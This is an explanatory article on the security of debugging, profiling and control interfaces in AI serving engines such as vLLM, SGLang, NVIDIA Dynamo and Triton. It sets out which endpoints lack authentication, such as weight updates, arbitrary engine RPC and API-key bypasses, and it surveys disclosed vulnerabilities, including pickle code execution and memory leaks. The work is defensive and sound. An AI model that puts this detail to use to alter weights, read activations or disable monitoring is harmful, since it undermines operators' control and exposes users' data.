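# Security of debugging and introspection interfaces in deployed AI model serving

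## Why production software disables debugging interfaces

Developers build debugging interfaces into a program so that they can inspect, profile, replay or control it while it runs. Such an interface may be a web page of performance figures, a console that accepts commands, a network port to which a debugger can attach, or a hidden parameter that skips a slow step during testing. The usual security advice is to remove or disable these interfaces before the software reaches customers, because an attacker who finds one can see and control what the developer could.

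The advice to disable debugging interfaces in production is older than large AI models, and it is an awkward fit for the software that runs them. A serving engine is the program that loads a trained model onto accelerator chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), and answers users' requests. Serving engines have ordinary debugging interfaces, and some also have introspection interfaces, which expose the model's internal numerical values while it runs. Operators can use these interfaces to detect harmful requests, and auditors can use them to examine the model, but an attacker can use them to read other people's data or alter the model's answers.

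### The rule and its sources

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains two public catalogues that give security teams a common vocabulary. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists mistakes in software and hardware, and the Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification (CAPEC) lists ways of exploiting them. Both include an entry on debugging interfaces.

MITRE's *CWE-489*, "Active Debug Code", covers products released with debugging code still enabled. MITRE explains that developers add "back door" code for testing and don't intend to ship it, so if it does ship, it creates an entry point that nobody considered in the product's design or tests. At the least, an attacker learns about the server's settings and mechanics. At worst, which MITRE says is often the case, the attacker gains complete control over the application and the server. In MITRE's example, a login page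 has an undocumented parameter that turns on a debug mode in which the page no longer checks the username and password, so anyone who knows about the parameter can get in. MITRE recommends removing debug code before deploying the application.

MITRE's *CAPEC-121* describes the same situation from the attacker's side. An adversary looks for a sample, demonstration, test or debug interface unintentionally left on in a production system, and uses it to gather information or reach functions that are otherwise unavailable. The harms MITRE lists include reading and modifying data, bypassing protections and executing unauthorised commands. MITRE also recommends that production systems not contain these interfaces at all. It rates the typical severity as high, the likelihood as low and the necessary skill as high, although it notes that a web browser is enough for some interfaces.

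A newer version of the rule appears in OpenSSF's *Secure Coding Guide for Python (pyscg) First Release* (2026), which introduced more than fifty rules from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. Under OpenSSF's *pyscg-0021*, developers should keep testing and troubleshooting tools in separate packages from the product. OpenSSF warns against practices such as leaving debugger ports open, including hidden functions that provide a command shell, and requiring operators to use superuser accounts to find a fault. According to OpenSSF, teams that think they must ship their debugging tools have usually skipped staged testing or written logs too poor to diagnose faults. The rule cites Red Hat Ceph Storage, a storage product in which one setting had left a web framework's interactive debugging shell switched on. An attacker without a password could reach the shell and escalate privileges,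 and the flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 on the standard severity scale.

### An ordinary example: the profiling page

A web server's profiling page is a better example than a debugging shell of how a developer's tool becomes an entry point for attackers, because the page looks harmless while the shell is obviously dangerous.

The standard library of Go, a programming language common in server software, contains a package called pprof that measures how a running program uses time and memory. Importing the package takes one line of code and has the side effect of registering profiling pages under /debug/pprof/ on the program's default web server. According to the package comment in Go (2010), programmers typically import it only for this side effect. If that server also answers public requests, the public can open the profiling pages, even though the developer wrote no code to publish them. The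 import may even be in a library that somebody else wrote.

In *Your pprof is showing* (2017), McLoughlin scanned the internet's address space for servers that returned the page, to find out how often this happens. He found at least 69 on one common port and at least 70 on another, then stopped after cloud providers objected to the scanning. These counts are minimums and give little indication of how common the mistake is, but they show that a stranger can find such pages with freely available tools, which is hard to reconcile with MITRE's high skill rating.

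A stranger who opens Go's *net/http/pprof* pages can see function names and file paths, and the profiles can show how much traffic a business handles. One page returns the command that started the program and its arguments, according to the documentation on Go 101, so it exposes any password passed that way. Contributors to the package's issue page noted that the stack traces include integer arguments, which can leak sensitive information. Taking a profile also slows the server, so repeated requests can be used for a denial-of-service attack. McLoughlin first reported that the pages also leaked source code, but withdrew the claim when another developer pointed out that he had tested on his own machine, where the profiler could read the source files.

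Developers disagree about how much this matters. On the issue page for Go's *net/http* package, McLoughlin argued that developers should have to register the debugging pages explicitly. Other contributors considered the exposure a user error, not serious enough to justify breaking compatibility with existing programs, and preferred a warning in the documentation. One reader wrote that he had been about to publish his own company's debugging pages when he found the discussion. Prometheus, a widely used monitoring system, enables the pages by default. When a user complained in the forum thread *Prometheus enables the pprof debug tool by default. How to disable pprof?*, someone replied that they were generally safe and no more sensitive than the rest of the system's interface. That answer is reasonable if only administrators can reach the server, but not if the server is on the open internet.

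### Four ways to apply the rule

Developers can leave the debugging interface out of the production build so that nobody can switch it on by mistake. Bearer's *Usage of active debug code (pprof enabled)*, a code scanner rule, recommends this for Go, using build tags to compile the profiling package only into non-production versions. However, a fault in production may then require a new build before anyone can examine it, and an operator who did not compile the software has little control over this. The last resort the Prometheus users could think of was to change the code and rebuild the program.

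A second option is to ship the feature switched off. An operator can then turn it on for an hour, but one wrong setting can also turn it on by mistake. MITRE lists configuration errors first among the reasons these interfaces remain in production.

Developers can also leave the feature on but require separate credentials to use it. The Go profiling pages have no authentication, so Invicti, a vendor of security scanners, shows developers how to add a check that admits only authorised users. The check must cover every route to the feature, which is easy to get wrong. In the serving engine vLLM, for example, the API key protects only addresses that begin with certain prefixes.

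Finally, the operator can keep the interface on an isolated network, or on a port that accepts connections only from the same machine. McLoughlin and Farsight Security both recommend the local port for profiling. Farsight's advice, hosted by DomainTools, concludes that if the pages are reachable only locally, there is "no downside to leaving them on". That holds as long as everyone on the machine is trustworthy. An attacker who gains access to the machine through another flaw, or who can make the public server fetch local addresses, can still reach the interface.

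Only the first of the four strictly follows MITRE's mitigation. The others leave the interface in place and restrict who can use it. This is closer to separation of privilege, which GCVE's *CWE-215*, an entry on sensitive information in debugging code, lists as a design-stage mitigation. Many operators combine these approaches.

### The path of a request through a serving engine

Whether these measures suit AI serving depends on what an interface can reach inside the engine. vLLM is a convenient example because it is open source and well documented. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces its code as of August 2025, and vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes its separate processes. On a machine with four GPUs, vLLM runs six processes: one web server, one engine core and four GPU workers.

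A request arrives at the web server as text. The server splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each represented by a number, and sends them to the engine core, where the request joins a queue. At every step, a scheduler selects which waiting and running requests to process next, normally many at once. The engine joins their tokens into one sequence and uses masks to ensure that each request is processed using only its own tokens. The GPU therefore processes requests from different customers in the same computation.

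The GPU workers hold the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The weights can take up a lot of memory. vLLM's developers give the example of a model with 405 billion weights, which fills about 810 gigabytes and would be spread over sixteen GPUs. An adapter, often called a LoRA after the most common technique, is a small set of extra weights that an operator loads on top of the main ones to change the model's behaviour, for example to suit it to one customer's documents.

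The workers send the tokens through the model's layers in order. For each token, a layer computes an activation, also called a hidden state, which is a long vector of numbers that the next layer takes as input. Activations encode information about the text so far. The layers also compute vectors called keys and values, which the engine stores in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for later tokens. vLLM divides the cache into blocks of sixteen tokens by default. If a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the engine can reuse the matching blocks, even when the requests come from different people.

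The model computes its logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary, from the last layer's activation at the final position. The engine then converts each token i's logit z_i into a probability, exp(z_i / T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j, where T is the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the choice is. The engine may intervene before it draws a token. If a customer has asked for output in a fixed format, for example, it sets the logits of all forbidden tokens to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero. It then draws one token, appends it to the request and runs the next step, in which only the new token has to go through the layers. The cycle repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit, and the web server returns the text to the user.

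The web server sends prompts to the engine core, and Gordic notes that it can also send control messages, such as an order to abort a request. Calls to an address on the web server can therefore affect processes deeper in the system, including the workers that hold the weights and activations.

### Read, write and execute access

The harms in MITRE's attack pattern correspond to three kinds of access that an interface can grant. Read access lets the caller see internal values, such as a profile of the server, the activations for a prompt or the full list of logits. Write access lets the caller alter an activation during the computation, load an adapter, replace the weights or pause the engine. Execute access lets the caller run code of their choice on the server.

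Execute access generally includes read and write access, since code running inside a GPU worker can read and overwrite whatever that worker holds in memory. Read and write access are more independent of each other. For example, a caller may be able to replace a model's weights but not see anyone's prompts, or see every activation but not change any. Read access can still lead to other kinds of access if the exposed values include a password or a key.

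How much each power matters depends on who holds it. A stranger on the network has no account and can use only what the operator has exposed, deliberately or by accident. A paying user has valid credentials for the public interface and may try them on addresses the operator never meant to offer. Another tenant is a customer whose requests run on the same server as the victim's. vLLM's *Security* guide states that the engine does not isolate tenants who share a server process, and advises operators who need isolation to run a separate instance for each tenant. An insider, such as an engineer at the company that runs the model, may have legitimate use of every debugging interface. If insiders share administrator accounts, which OpenSSF warns against, it is hard to tell afterwards which of them did what. The owner of the host machine, often a cloud provider, controls the hardware and operating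 system and so can ordinarily read a program's memory directly, without a debugging interface.

The four ways of applying the rule differ greatly in how well they protect against these people. An isolated network stops the stranger and the paying user but not the insider, who works inside it. Separate credentials help against a tenant who tries to call the interface, but do nothing about a cache that the engine shares between tenants by design. Leaving the feature out of the build also constrains an insider who can't deploy a different build. None of the four does much against the owner of the machine.

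### The assumption behind the rule

The rule is based on the idea that a finished product does not need its debugging features because developers have already found the faults. This is roughly true of ordinary software. However, McLoughlin, who warned against exposed profiling pages, also called them invaluable for faults that appear only in production. OpenSSF would answer that better testing and logs make most such tools unnecessary, which is persuasive for a payroll system or a web shop.

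The case for disabling debugging interfaces is less persuasive for a model server. Developers cannot determine a model's behaviour from its source code, because the behaviour comes from the weights, and tests before release cover only a small fraction of what users will type. Some methods for detecting problems after release read the model's activations while it answers, so an operator who removes all internal access also loses those monitors. Changing a running model is also routine. Some developers train a model by having the serving engine generate answers and sending it new weights as training proceeds, and vLLM has an endpoint for updating the weights this way. vLLM's developers say that their development endpoints should never be enabled in production, but they class the weight-update endpoint as an operational control rather than a development endpoint.

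MITRE's attack pattern covers interfaces that someone left on by mistake. It does not cover a weight-update endpoint that an operator needs every day, but an outsider who can reach that endpoint can still change the model's output for every user.

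## The inspection and control interfaces in AI serving engines

The weight-update endpoint is one of dozens of network addresses and start-up options that let an operator inspect or change a running model. vLLM and SGLang, another open-source serving engine, each have many of them, and NVIDIA's Dynamo, which coordinates engine processes across many machines, adds more. Their developers have made different choices about which interfaces are on by default and what a caller must present to use them, and changed several of those choices during 2026.

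### vLLM's endpoints

An endpoint is an address on the web server, such as /pause, that accepts one kind of request. As of September 2026, vLLM enables its development endpoints only if the operator sets the environment variable VLLM_SERVER_DEV_MODE to 1 before starting the server. vLLM's security guide lists eight. One returns the server's detailed configuration, three empty its caches, and three control or report whether the engine is asleep. A stranger who could call these seven could interrupt the service and see its configuration, but not much more.

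The eighth, /collective_rpc, is far more powerful. RPC stands for remote procedure call, a request that names a method inside a program and makes the program run it. Most endpoints run one fixed function, but this one lets the caller choose the method, so the caller can do whatever the engine's own methods can do to the weights, the caches and the computation. vLLM's developers call it "extremely dangerous". None of the eight endpoints requires a key, even if the operator has set one. A single variable copied from a test machine's configuration turns on all of them.

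Two other vLLM features are enabled by their own options. Starting vLLM with --profiler-config adds two endpoints that start and stop the profiler of PyTorch, the library in which vLLM runs its models. The developers intend these endpoints only for local work. Another flag adds /tokenizer_info, which returns the tokenizer's settings and the chat template, which the server uses to format a conversation as the single text that the model reads. This endpoint is read-only, but the template can contain wording that an operator would rather keep private.

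The endpoints that vLLM's developers class as operational controls have no such switch. Any server whose model generates text has /pause, which stops generation; /abort_requests, which discards work in progress; and /update_weights, which replaces the model's weights. An earlier version of vLLM's guide listed only /pause, /resume and a scaling command as operational controls and described them as always enabled. The weight-update endpoints were added to the list later.

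vLLM therefore has a switch for emptying a cache but none for replacing the model. This makes sense if the switch is meant to separate developers' tools from operators' tools. It makes less sense as protection against a stranger, who could do more lasting harm with /update_weights than with most of the development endpoints.

An operator can also open a second port, which is closed by default, with `--grpc-port`. gRPC is a protocol that programs use to call each other's functions, and vLLM's implementation has no authentication or encryption. According to vLLM's developers, anyone who can reach the port can generate text, pause the engine, put it to sleep or start a weight update that the operator has configured. The port listens on the same network address as the web server, so if that server faces the internet, the gRPC port does too unless a firewall blocks it.

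Endpoint plugins let third-party packages add endpoints to vLLM's web server. Plugin code can call the engine's methods in the same way as /collective_rpc, so the developers advise operators to use only plugins they trust as much as vLLM itself. vLLM loads an endpoint plugin only if the operator names it in the VLLM_PLUGINS setting, but it loads other kinds of plugin automatically unless the operator restricts them. A plugin may have one part for the web server and another for the engine. Approving the web server part does not mean the operator has reviewed or restricted the engine part, which can load in every worker process.

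### What vLLM's API key covers

vLLM checks the key set with --api-key only on some paths, though an operator might expect it to protect the whole server. As of September 2026, a request needs the key if its path begins with /v1, /v2 or /inference. The earlier version of vLLM's guide listed only /v1. Most of the /v1 paths imitate OpenAI's public interface, which many client programs already support. The control endpoints are on the same web server but outside these prefixes, so they accept requests without a key.

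The key does not even fully restrict access to the model's answers. The /invocations endpoint, which exists for compatibility with Amazon's model-hosting service SageMaker, passes requests to the same functions as the /v1 endpoints. A caller without a key can use it to generate text at the operator's expense. vLLM's developers single out this endpoint as a concern in both versions of the guide.

The September 2026 guide is inconsistent about a similar address, /inference/v1/generate. It lists the address both among the endpoints that require the key and among those an attacker could use to avoid the key. The earlier guide classed it as unprotected, so the second listing is probably left over from before the developers extended the key to the /inference prefix. Operators who need to know whether the address is protected should test their own version.

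vLLM's API key has only one level of privilege. vLLM can load and unload adapters while it runs, through endpoints whose paths begin with /v1. This feature is off by default, and turning it on requires two separate settings. Once it is on, the key that lets a customer chat with the model also lets that customer load an adapter. vLLM's developers warn against enabling the feature on any server that untrusted clients can reach, and advise operators who need it to restrict those endpoints to administrators by other means.

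### A server with only an API key

If an operator starts vLLM with --api-key and none of the optional features, a caller without the key can still use much of the server. vLLM's developers consider a reverse proxy the most effective remedy. The proxy is a separate program that receives outside requests and passes on only those the operator has approved. In the example below, it forwards requests for /v1/chat/completions and /v1/models and rejects all others.

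| Request without the key | Sent directly to vLLM | Sent through the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, through /v1/chat/completions | vLLM refuses it | The proxy forwards it and vLLM refuses it |
| Generate text, through /invocations | Succeeds | The proxy rejects it |
| Score or classify text, through /score or /classify | vLLM does not check for a key | The proxy rejects it |
| Stop the service, through /pause or /abort_requests | Succeeds | The proxy rejects it |
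| Replace the weights, through /update_weights | vLLM does not check for a key, but the update also needs a working weight-transfer connection | The proxy rejects it |
| Read the software version and current load, through /version and /load | Succeeds | The proxy rejects it |
| Run engine methods, profile the server or read the chat template | Fails, because the endpoints do not exist | The proxy rejects it |
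| Connect to the port that PyTorch uses between processes | Succeeds unless a firewall blocks the port | The proxy has no effect, because the connection does not pass through it |

The table includes PyTorch's internal port because operators can easily overlook it. vLLM uses PyTorch's communication features even on a single machine, and in one common mode PyTorch opens a port that listens on all of the machine's network interfaces. PyTorch's developers designed these features for private networks and left out authorisation to make them faster. The proxy handles only web requests, so the operator also needs a firewall to protect this port. The firewall must also protect vLLM's own web port, since an attacker who can connect to it directly can bypass the proxy.

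The list of allowed paths has to be exact, because allowing everything under /v1 also allows the endpoints that load adapters, if that feature is on. An exact list can still fail if an endpoint plugin registers a path that vLLM already uses, such as /v1/chat/completions. vLLM does not check for such conflicts, so the plugin can silently take over the path, and the proxy will keep forwarding requests to the plugin.

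A proxy that checks only paths also does not inspect the contents of the requests it permits. If a model accepts images, a user can send the web address of an image for vLLM to fetch. That request comes from inside the operator's network, so it may reach services that outsiders cannot. vLLM's developers recommend restricting the domains from which the server fetches media and refusing redirects, which could otherwise lead from a permitted domain to a forbidden one.

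Even a perfect list leaves the control endpoints unauthenticated on the internal network. A training program that needs to call /update_weights does so over that network, where any other program can make the same call. The proxy, like an isolated network, blocks outside callers but doesn't distinguish the trainer from other internal programs.

### SGLang's access to the model's internals

SGLang provides more ways to access the numbers inside the model, mostly through options that the operator sets when starting the server. According to the July 2026 documentation, these options are all off by default. The web server accepts connections only from programs on the same machine unless the operator gives it another address.

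The --enable-return-hidden-states option gives direct read access to a model's activations by letting the server return them with its answers. The setting applies to the whole server, so an operator who turns it on for a safety monitor must ensure that ordinary customers don't also receive the activations. Related options apply to "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only a few of their component networks, called experts, for each token. These options return which experts each layer chose.

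SGLang's --forward-hooks option takes a list of hooks, which are functions that run whenever a chosen layer runs and can read or replace its output. Each entry names the layers, with wildcards allowed, and the Python function that creates the hook, which SGLang loads into the process that runs the model. Whoever controls the option can therefore read and change layer outputs and run code in that process. A customer can't set the option through a request, but SGLang can also read its options from a configuration file, so an insider who can edit that file can add a hook that takes effect at the next restart, provided the hook's code is on the machine.

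A group of "debug tensor dump" options saves the model's internal values to a folder, for all layers or a selection. One of them, `--debug-tensor-dump-inject`, instead feeds every layer an input taken from a version of the model written in JAX, a different library for numerical computing. This is probably meant to help developers compare the two implementations. If each layer starts from the JAX version's values, an error in one layer cannot spread to the next, and the developer can see which layer is at fault. The option is a traditional debugging feature with no obvious use while serving customers, but it overwrites the model's activations just as a hook can.

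The most open-ended option is `--enable-custom-logit-processor`, which lets users supply their own logit processor, a piece of code that adjusts the scores of possible next tokens before the engine chooses one. It is the only one of these features that SGLang's developers expressly describe as disabled "for security". The reason is clear, since the option lets users supply code for the engine to run, which only the operator can do with forward hooks.

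Some of SGLang's other diagnostic features save customers' data, though they look harmless. If the operator names a folder for crash dumps, SGLang saves recent and unfinished requests there when the server fails, and on NVIDIA hardware it also arranges for a copy of the GPU's memory. Request logging is off by default. When turned on, it records part of each prompt and answer at its normal level and records them in full at its highest level. Anyone with access to the saved files or the server's log can read customers' text.

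SGLang's developers also built a feature for debugging in production, the KV cache "canary", which checks stored keys and values for corruption. One mode stops the server at the first error, which suits automated tests. Another only logs the error, and the developers label this mode safe for production. The same check can therefore stay in the finished product if its effects are limited.

### The separate admin key

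SGLang now protects its endpoints for changing a running server more strictly than vLLM does. They include commands to pause generation, release memory, update the weights and record how often the model uses each expert. According to SGLang's current documentation, these admin endpoints return a 403 (Forbidden) error until the operator sets a separate admin key, and every call must then include that key. A user's ordinary API key does not give access to them.

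SGLang's documentation adopted this rule at some point between late July and early September 2026. In November 2025, the settings that SGLang printed at start-up included an API key but no admin key. By July 2026 there was an admin key, but the documentation stated that callers needed it only "when this is set", so the endpoints lacked that protection if an operator never set one. SGLang's guide to reinforcement learning described the weight-update endpoints in June 2026 without mentioning error 403, but by 3 September it had a notice that the server refuses these calls until an admin key exists.

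Security researchers drew attention to the old default around the same time. On 30 July, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published six vulnerabilities in SGLang. One allowed an outsider to copy all of a model's weights through endpoints exposed on a server with no keys. MITRE's *CVE-2026-15977* records another of the six, which affects versions up to 0.5.15 on servers where the operator had set only the admin key. The admin key therefore existed by that version. The timing suggests that the disclosure hastened the new rule, but SGLang's guide gives no reason for the rule.

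After the change, the admin endpoints stay closed if an operator never thinks about them, whereas the old rule left them open. However, training programs that call these endpoints without a key stop working until somebody adds one.

The developers of SGLang-Omni, a sister project, had decided that this drawback was too great. SGLang-Omni serves models that run as a pipeline of several stages, and it has a similar set of commands for updating weights. In June 2026, SGLang's *RL Admin Control* documented those commands as unauthenticated by default "for backward compatibility". Contributors to Go had given much the same reason for leaving its profiling pages unchanged.

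SGLang applies a looser rule to /flush_cache, which empties the cache. This endpoint requires the admin key only if the operator has set one. Emptying the cache can't change the model, but it slows the server by making it repeat work.

### Control routes in NVIDIA Dynamo

Large operators often manage many engine processes with another layer of software, which can have its own control interfaces. When one such layer, Dynamo, runs SGLang, customers send requests to a shared front end, while each worker can have a separate "system server" for metrics and control. NVIDIA's *Reference Guide* lists nine fixed control routes on the system server for starting and stopping profiling, releasing and reclaiming GPU memory, and updating the weights from several sources.

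An operator can add routes to other SGLang methods by listing them in the --engine-route option when starting the worker. The option adds no routes by default, and Dynamo refuses to start if an entry is malformed or names a private method. Through these routes, a caller can supply arguments to a listed method but cannot choose a different one. This is much narrower than vLLM's /collective_rpc, where the caller names the method in the request.

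NVIDIA advises operators to treat each added route as remote administrative access, list only the routes they need and restrict network access to the system server. Restricting access matters because these routes call SGLang's Python methods directly, without going through its web server. SGLang's 403 rule applies to requests that arrive at the web server, so it presumably does not protect these routes. An operator who has set an admin key in SGLang could still have an open route to the same function through Dynamo.

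### Why a running server accepts new weights

The weight-update endpoints come from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model produces answers, a program or person scores them, and a trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Serving engines are good at producing the many answers this requires. But each training step leaves the engine running an outdated model, so, as SGLang's developers explain, it needs new weights after every step.

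Restarting the engine each time would be slow. It would have to read the weights from disk again and repeat its preparations for the GPU. Instead, the trainer sends the weights to the running process. SGLang offers three ways to do this:

- The trainer saves the weights to disk and tells the engine where to find them. This is the simplest method, and it also lets an operator add new servers by pointing them at the same files.
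- If the trainer and the engine share the same GPUs, the trainer can pass the weights directly in memory.
- If they run on separate machines, the trainer can broadcast the weights over a dedicated network connection.

The trainer makes the calls in a fixed order: it pauses generation, updates the weights and then lets the engine continue. It can discard unfinished requests, return them to the queue or freeze them in place. SGLang normally empties the KV cache after an update, because the old weights produced the stored keys and values. The /pause call prevents a training program from changing the model in the middle of a computation, but a stranger could also use it to stop the service.

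If a request starts before a weight update and finishes after it, the answer contains tokens from two versions of the model. SGLang can report which version produced which tokens, which helps with bookkeeping but does not prove which weights were in use. The caller supplies the version label, and another admin endpoint can change it without changing the weights. SGLang-Omni has a stronger check. Its /weights_checker endpoint computes a cryptographic checksum from the weights in memory, which an operator could compare with a known value. SGLang's developers note that the worker cannot answer requests during a full check.

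Serving engines have weight-update endpoints for these uses, but not every server needs them. A company may train on one group of machines and serve customers on another, and the second group may never need to change its weights without a restart. vLLM includes /update_weights on any server that generates text, even if no one is training with it. SGLang's 403 rule suits this arrangement better, because an operator who isn't training can block the endpoints by leaving the admin key unset.

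Training needs also make it hard to decide which interfaces count as debugging tools. vLLM's developers class /sleep as a development endpoint, but SGLang's developers recommend their equivalent for every cycle of training on shared GPUs. It releases the GPU memory that holds the weights and the KV cache while keeping the process alive, so the trainer can use that memory. vLLM's gRPC port, which its developers describe as a control service, also lets a caller put the engine to sleep. Profiling is classified inconsistently too. vLLM's developers reserve it for local development, while NVIDIA includes it among Dynamo's standard control routes. Removing every endpoint that vLLM's developers class as a development endpoint would remove /sleep but leave /update_weights.

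## Server compromises that began with debugging or monitoring features

Security researchers have found ways into AI servers through profiling pages, a crash-replay script, an error message, uploaded model files and the messages that an engine's processes exchange. Leaving debugging features out of the product would have prevented some of these flaws, but others were in functions that the server needs for its ordinary work. For most of the flaws, the only evidence is a report from the researchers who found them. Evidence of real attacks comes mainly from one campaign against Ray, a system for running programs on many machines, and from honeypots, decoy servers that record what visitors do.

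### Profiling pages in NVIDIA's GPU monitor

NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter reads GPU temperature, memory use, power consumption and errors, and publishes them on a web page for Prometheus to collect. In 2026, security researchers at Lava found that many exporters also served Go's profiling pages. According to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*, the team found the same pages when they ran NVIDIA's official software unchanged, having first assumed that operators had misconfigured their servers.

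Lava scanned the internet four times between March and May 2026 and found more than 2,000 servers whose exporter was open to anyone. These servers reported more than 12,000 GPUs and belonged to nearly 300 organisations. About a quarter of them also served the profiling pages. Some of those pages keep a request open for as long as the caller specifies, so a stranger can crash the exporter by sending enough requests at once to use up memory. The operator then can't see whether the GPUs are healthy. The extra load can also slow training or serving on the same machine, especially if the operator has set no limit on the exporter's resources.

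NVIDIA disclosed the flaw on 28 July 2026 as CVE-2026-47483 (a CVE number identifies a publicly recorded vulnerability) and rated its severity 8.2 out of 10. *CVE-2026-47483* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, mentions information disclosure as well as denial of service. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) listed no known exploitation on the day of disclosure. In version 4.8.2 and later, the profiling pages are off unless the operator turns them on.

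This is the situation that MITRE's entry on active debug code describes, and disabling the feature fixed it. Anyone who can reach an updated exporter can still see each GPU's exact model, how busy it is and whether it has errors, because the exporter is designed to publish that information. Lava also found 12,096 public servers running Node Exporter, a similar tool that monitors the whole machine. Some revealed host names and the exact versions of the operating system and firmware, which an attacker can use to choose known vulnerabilities to try. Operators can't solve this by disabling a debugging feature, so Lava's Michael Katchinskiy advises them to keep exporters on a private network address behind a firewall.

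Monitoring software can also accidentally grant write access. AMD found that its GPU exporter could let a remote attacker without credentials change the GPUs' configuration (CVE-2026-0481). AMD attributes the flaw to the exporter accepting connections on any network address. The flaw affected only the Debian Linux package, and AMD considers the risk much lower in data centres with strict firewalls.

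### Pickle and SGLang's replay script

SGLang's developers wrote a script, replay_request_dump.py, that reproduces faults by resending the requests saved in a crash dump. In March 2026, CERT/CC reported that the script would run an attacker's code if the attacker had supplied or altered the saved file (CVE-2026-3989). The cause was the file's format, pickle.

Python programs use pickle to turn objects in memory into bytes that they can store or send to another process. JSON holds only plain values, such as text, numbers and lists, but Python objects can be more complicated, so a pickle file also contains instructions for rebuilding them. An instruction can make the loader call a particular Python function with particular arguments. Normally, the function recreates the object that the program saved. But whoever writes the file chooses the function, and some Python functions run system commands.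 The loader follows the instructions while it reads the file, so an attacker's code runs before the program can inspect the result and reject it.

CERT/CC strongly discourages developers from using pickle and suggests formats such as JSON or msgpack, a compact format for plain data. It describes the replay flaw in SGLang as having low applicability but high impact. An attacker would need to write to the crash folder or trick a developer into replaying a malicious file. SGLang's developers fixed the replay script in version 0.5.10.

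Leaving the script off production servers, as OpenSSF's rule about separate packages requires, would have protected those servers, but not a developer who copied the crash file to another computer and replayed it there. Turning off crash dumps would have removed one place for an attacker to plant a file, but it would also have removed the information the developer needed to find the fault.

### A dashboard and a connection test

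Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) note in *InferD* that Ray's documentation describes its dashboard as unauthenticated by design, because the developers assume that a firewall protects the cluster. Some operators had no firewall, and in the ShadowRay campaign, which the security company Oligo reported in 2024, attackers exploited Ray's cluster interface on exposed machines (CVE-2023-48022).

The web server behind Ray's monitoring dashboard also accepts jobs, which are programs for the cluster to run, so anyone who can reach it can run code on the cluster. Disabling the dashboard would have closed this route, but operators would have lost a convenient way to submit work from outside the cluster. The firewall that Ray's developers assumed would be in place would have blocked strangers while letting operators keep the dashboard.

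Hammouchi and Lenzini also recorded an attack on a testing feature. Their honeypot, InferD, imitates nine kinds of self-hosted AI service and several commercial ones, but never runs anything visitors send. It imitates LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to models from many providers. LiteLLM has a function that tests the connection to an external tool, and in a vulnerable version this function starts any program the caller names. Three sources used this function to send InferD a program for stealing cloud credentials. At the time, the attack did not match any single known CVE.

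An operator could have prevented this attack by removing the connection test from production, and the gateway would still have forwarded requests. But a filter that looks only for known vulnerabilities would probably have missed the attack.

### An error message in Triton

In 2025, researchers at Wiz found that an unauthenticated attacker could take full control of NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, which runs models from several machine-learning libraries. The attack combined three flaws, and the first was in an error message.

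Triton's processes exchange data through regions of shared memory. Each private region has a unique name that outsiders should not know. *NVIDIA Triton Vulnerabilities Could Let Attackers Hijack AI Inference Servers* (Jackson, 2025) explains that a large, specially crafted request could trigger an error message containing the full name of a private region.

Triton also lets users pass data to a model through shared memory, which is faster than sending it with each request. Users name the memory region to use, but Triton did not check that it belonged to them. An attacker could submit the private name from the error message and gain read and write access to Triton's internal data. The attacker could then write false internal messages there to make the server load malicious models or bypass security checks.

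Disabling a debugging interface would not have prevented this, because the error message went to an ordinary user and the shared-memory feature exists to improve performance. A less detailed message would have broken this chain of flaws, so the principle behind the debugging rule would have helped a little. But Triton still would not have checked who owned the memory, and an attacker who learned the name another way could have used it. NVIDIA fixed the three flaws (CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334) in version 25.07.

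### Model creation in Ollama

Ollama is a popular program for running open models on your own computer or server. It lets users upload a model file and create a new model from it. In 2026, researchers at Cyera found that Ollama did not properly check the size stated in the file against the file's actual length (CVE-2026-7482). If the stated size was too large, Ollama read past the end of the data into other parts of its memory and copied their contents into the new model. An attacker could then use another standard function to send that model to their own server.

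According to The Hacker News, the copied memory could include API keys, system prompts and other users' conversations. Programmers often connect Ollama to coding assistants, and the memory could then also include the output of those assistants' tools. Ollama requires no authentication by default, so the attacker did not need an account.

Removing debugging features would not have prevented this attack, because uploading, creating and sending models are ordinary functions of the product. Ollama's developers fixed the memory error in version 0.17.1. An operator whose server only has to answer prompts could have blocked the attack with a proxy that permits chat requests and rejects everything else. The proxy protects the server even before anyone discovers the flaw, but it is unsuitable for people who use Ollama to manage their models remotely.

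### Pickle in internal messages

The processes in a serving engine exchange messages, and the developers of several engines used Python's pickle format to encode them. Oligo traced this unsafe use of pickle to Meta's software for its Llama models, which used the ZeroMQ messaging library to receive pickled objects through a network port. Anyone who could reach the port could therefore run code on the server (CVE-2024-50050). Meta patched the flaw in October 2024.

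Oligo then found almost the same code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve and Modular's Max Server, and called the pattern ShadowMQ. Developers had copied it from one project to another in at least some cases. SGLang's file contained a note that its code came from vLLM, and Modular's developers had copied code from both.

The Hacker News reported in November 2025 that NVIDIA and Modular had fixed their versions (CVE-2025-23254 and CVE-2025-60455). Sarathi-Serve was still unpatched, and SGLang's fixes were incomplete. vLLM's developers had not fixed the affected code (CVE-2025-30165) but had made a newer engine the default.

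The engine's processes need these message channels to communicate, so an operator can't simply remove them like a debugging feature. Like PyTorch's internal port, they also bypass the web proxy, so the operator needs a firewall, and the developers need to replace pickle.

The two other SGLang flaws that CERT/CC described in March 2026 were of this kind. One was in the multimodal generation module, which produces images and other media (CVE-2026-3059), and the other was in a system that encodes inputs separately from the rest of the model (CVE-2026-3060). Both loaded pickled messages without checking who had sent them. A server was vulnerable only if its operator had enabled one of these features and an attacker could reach the port. Disabling unused features would therefore have protected many servers, but not those whose operators needed the features to serve customers.

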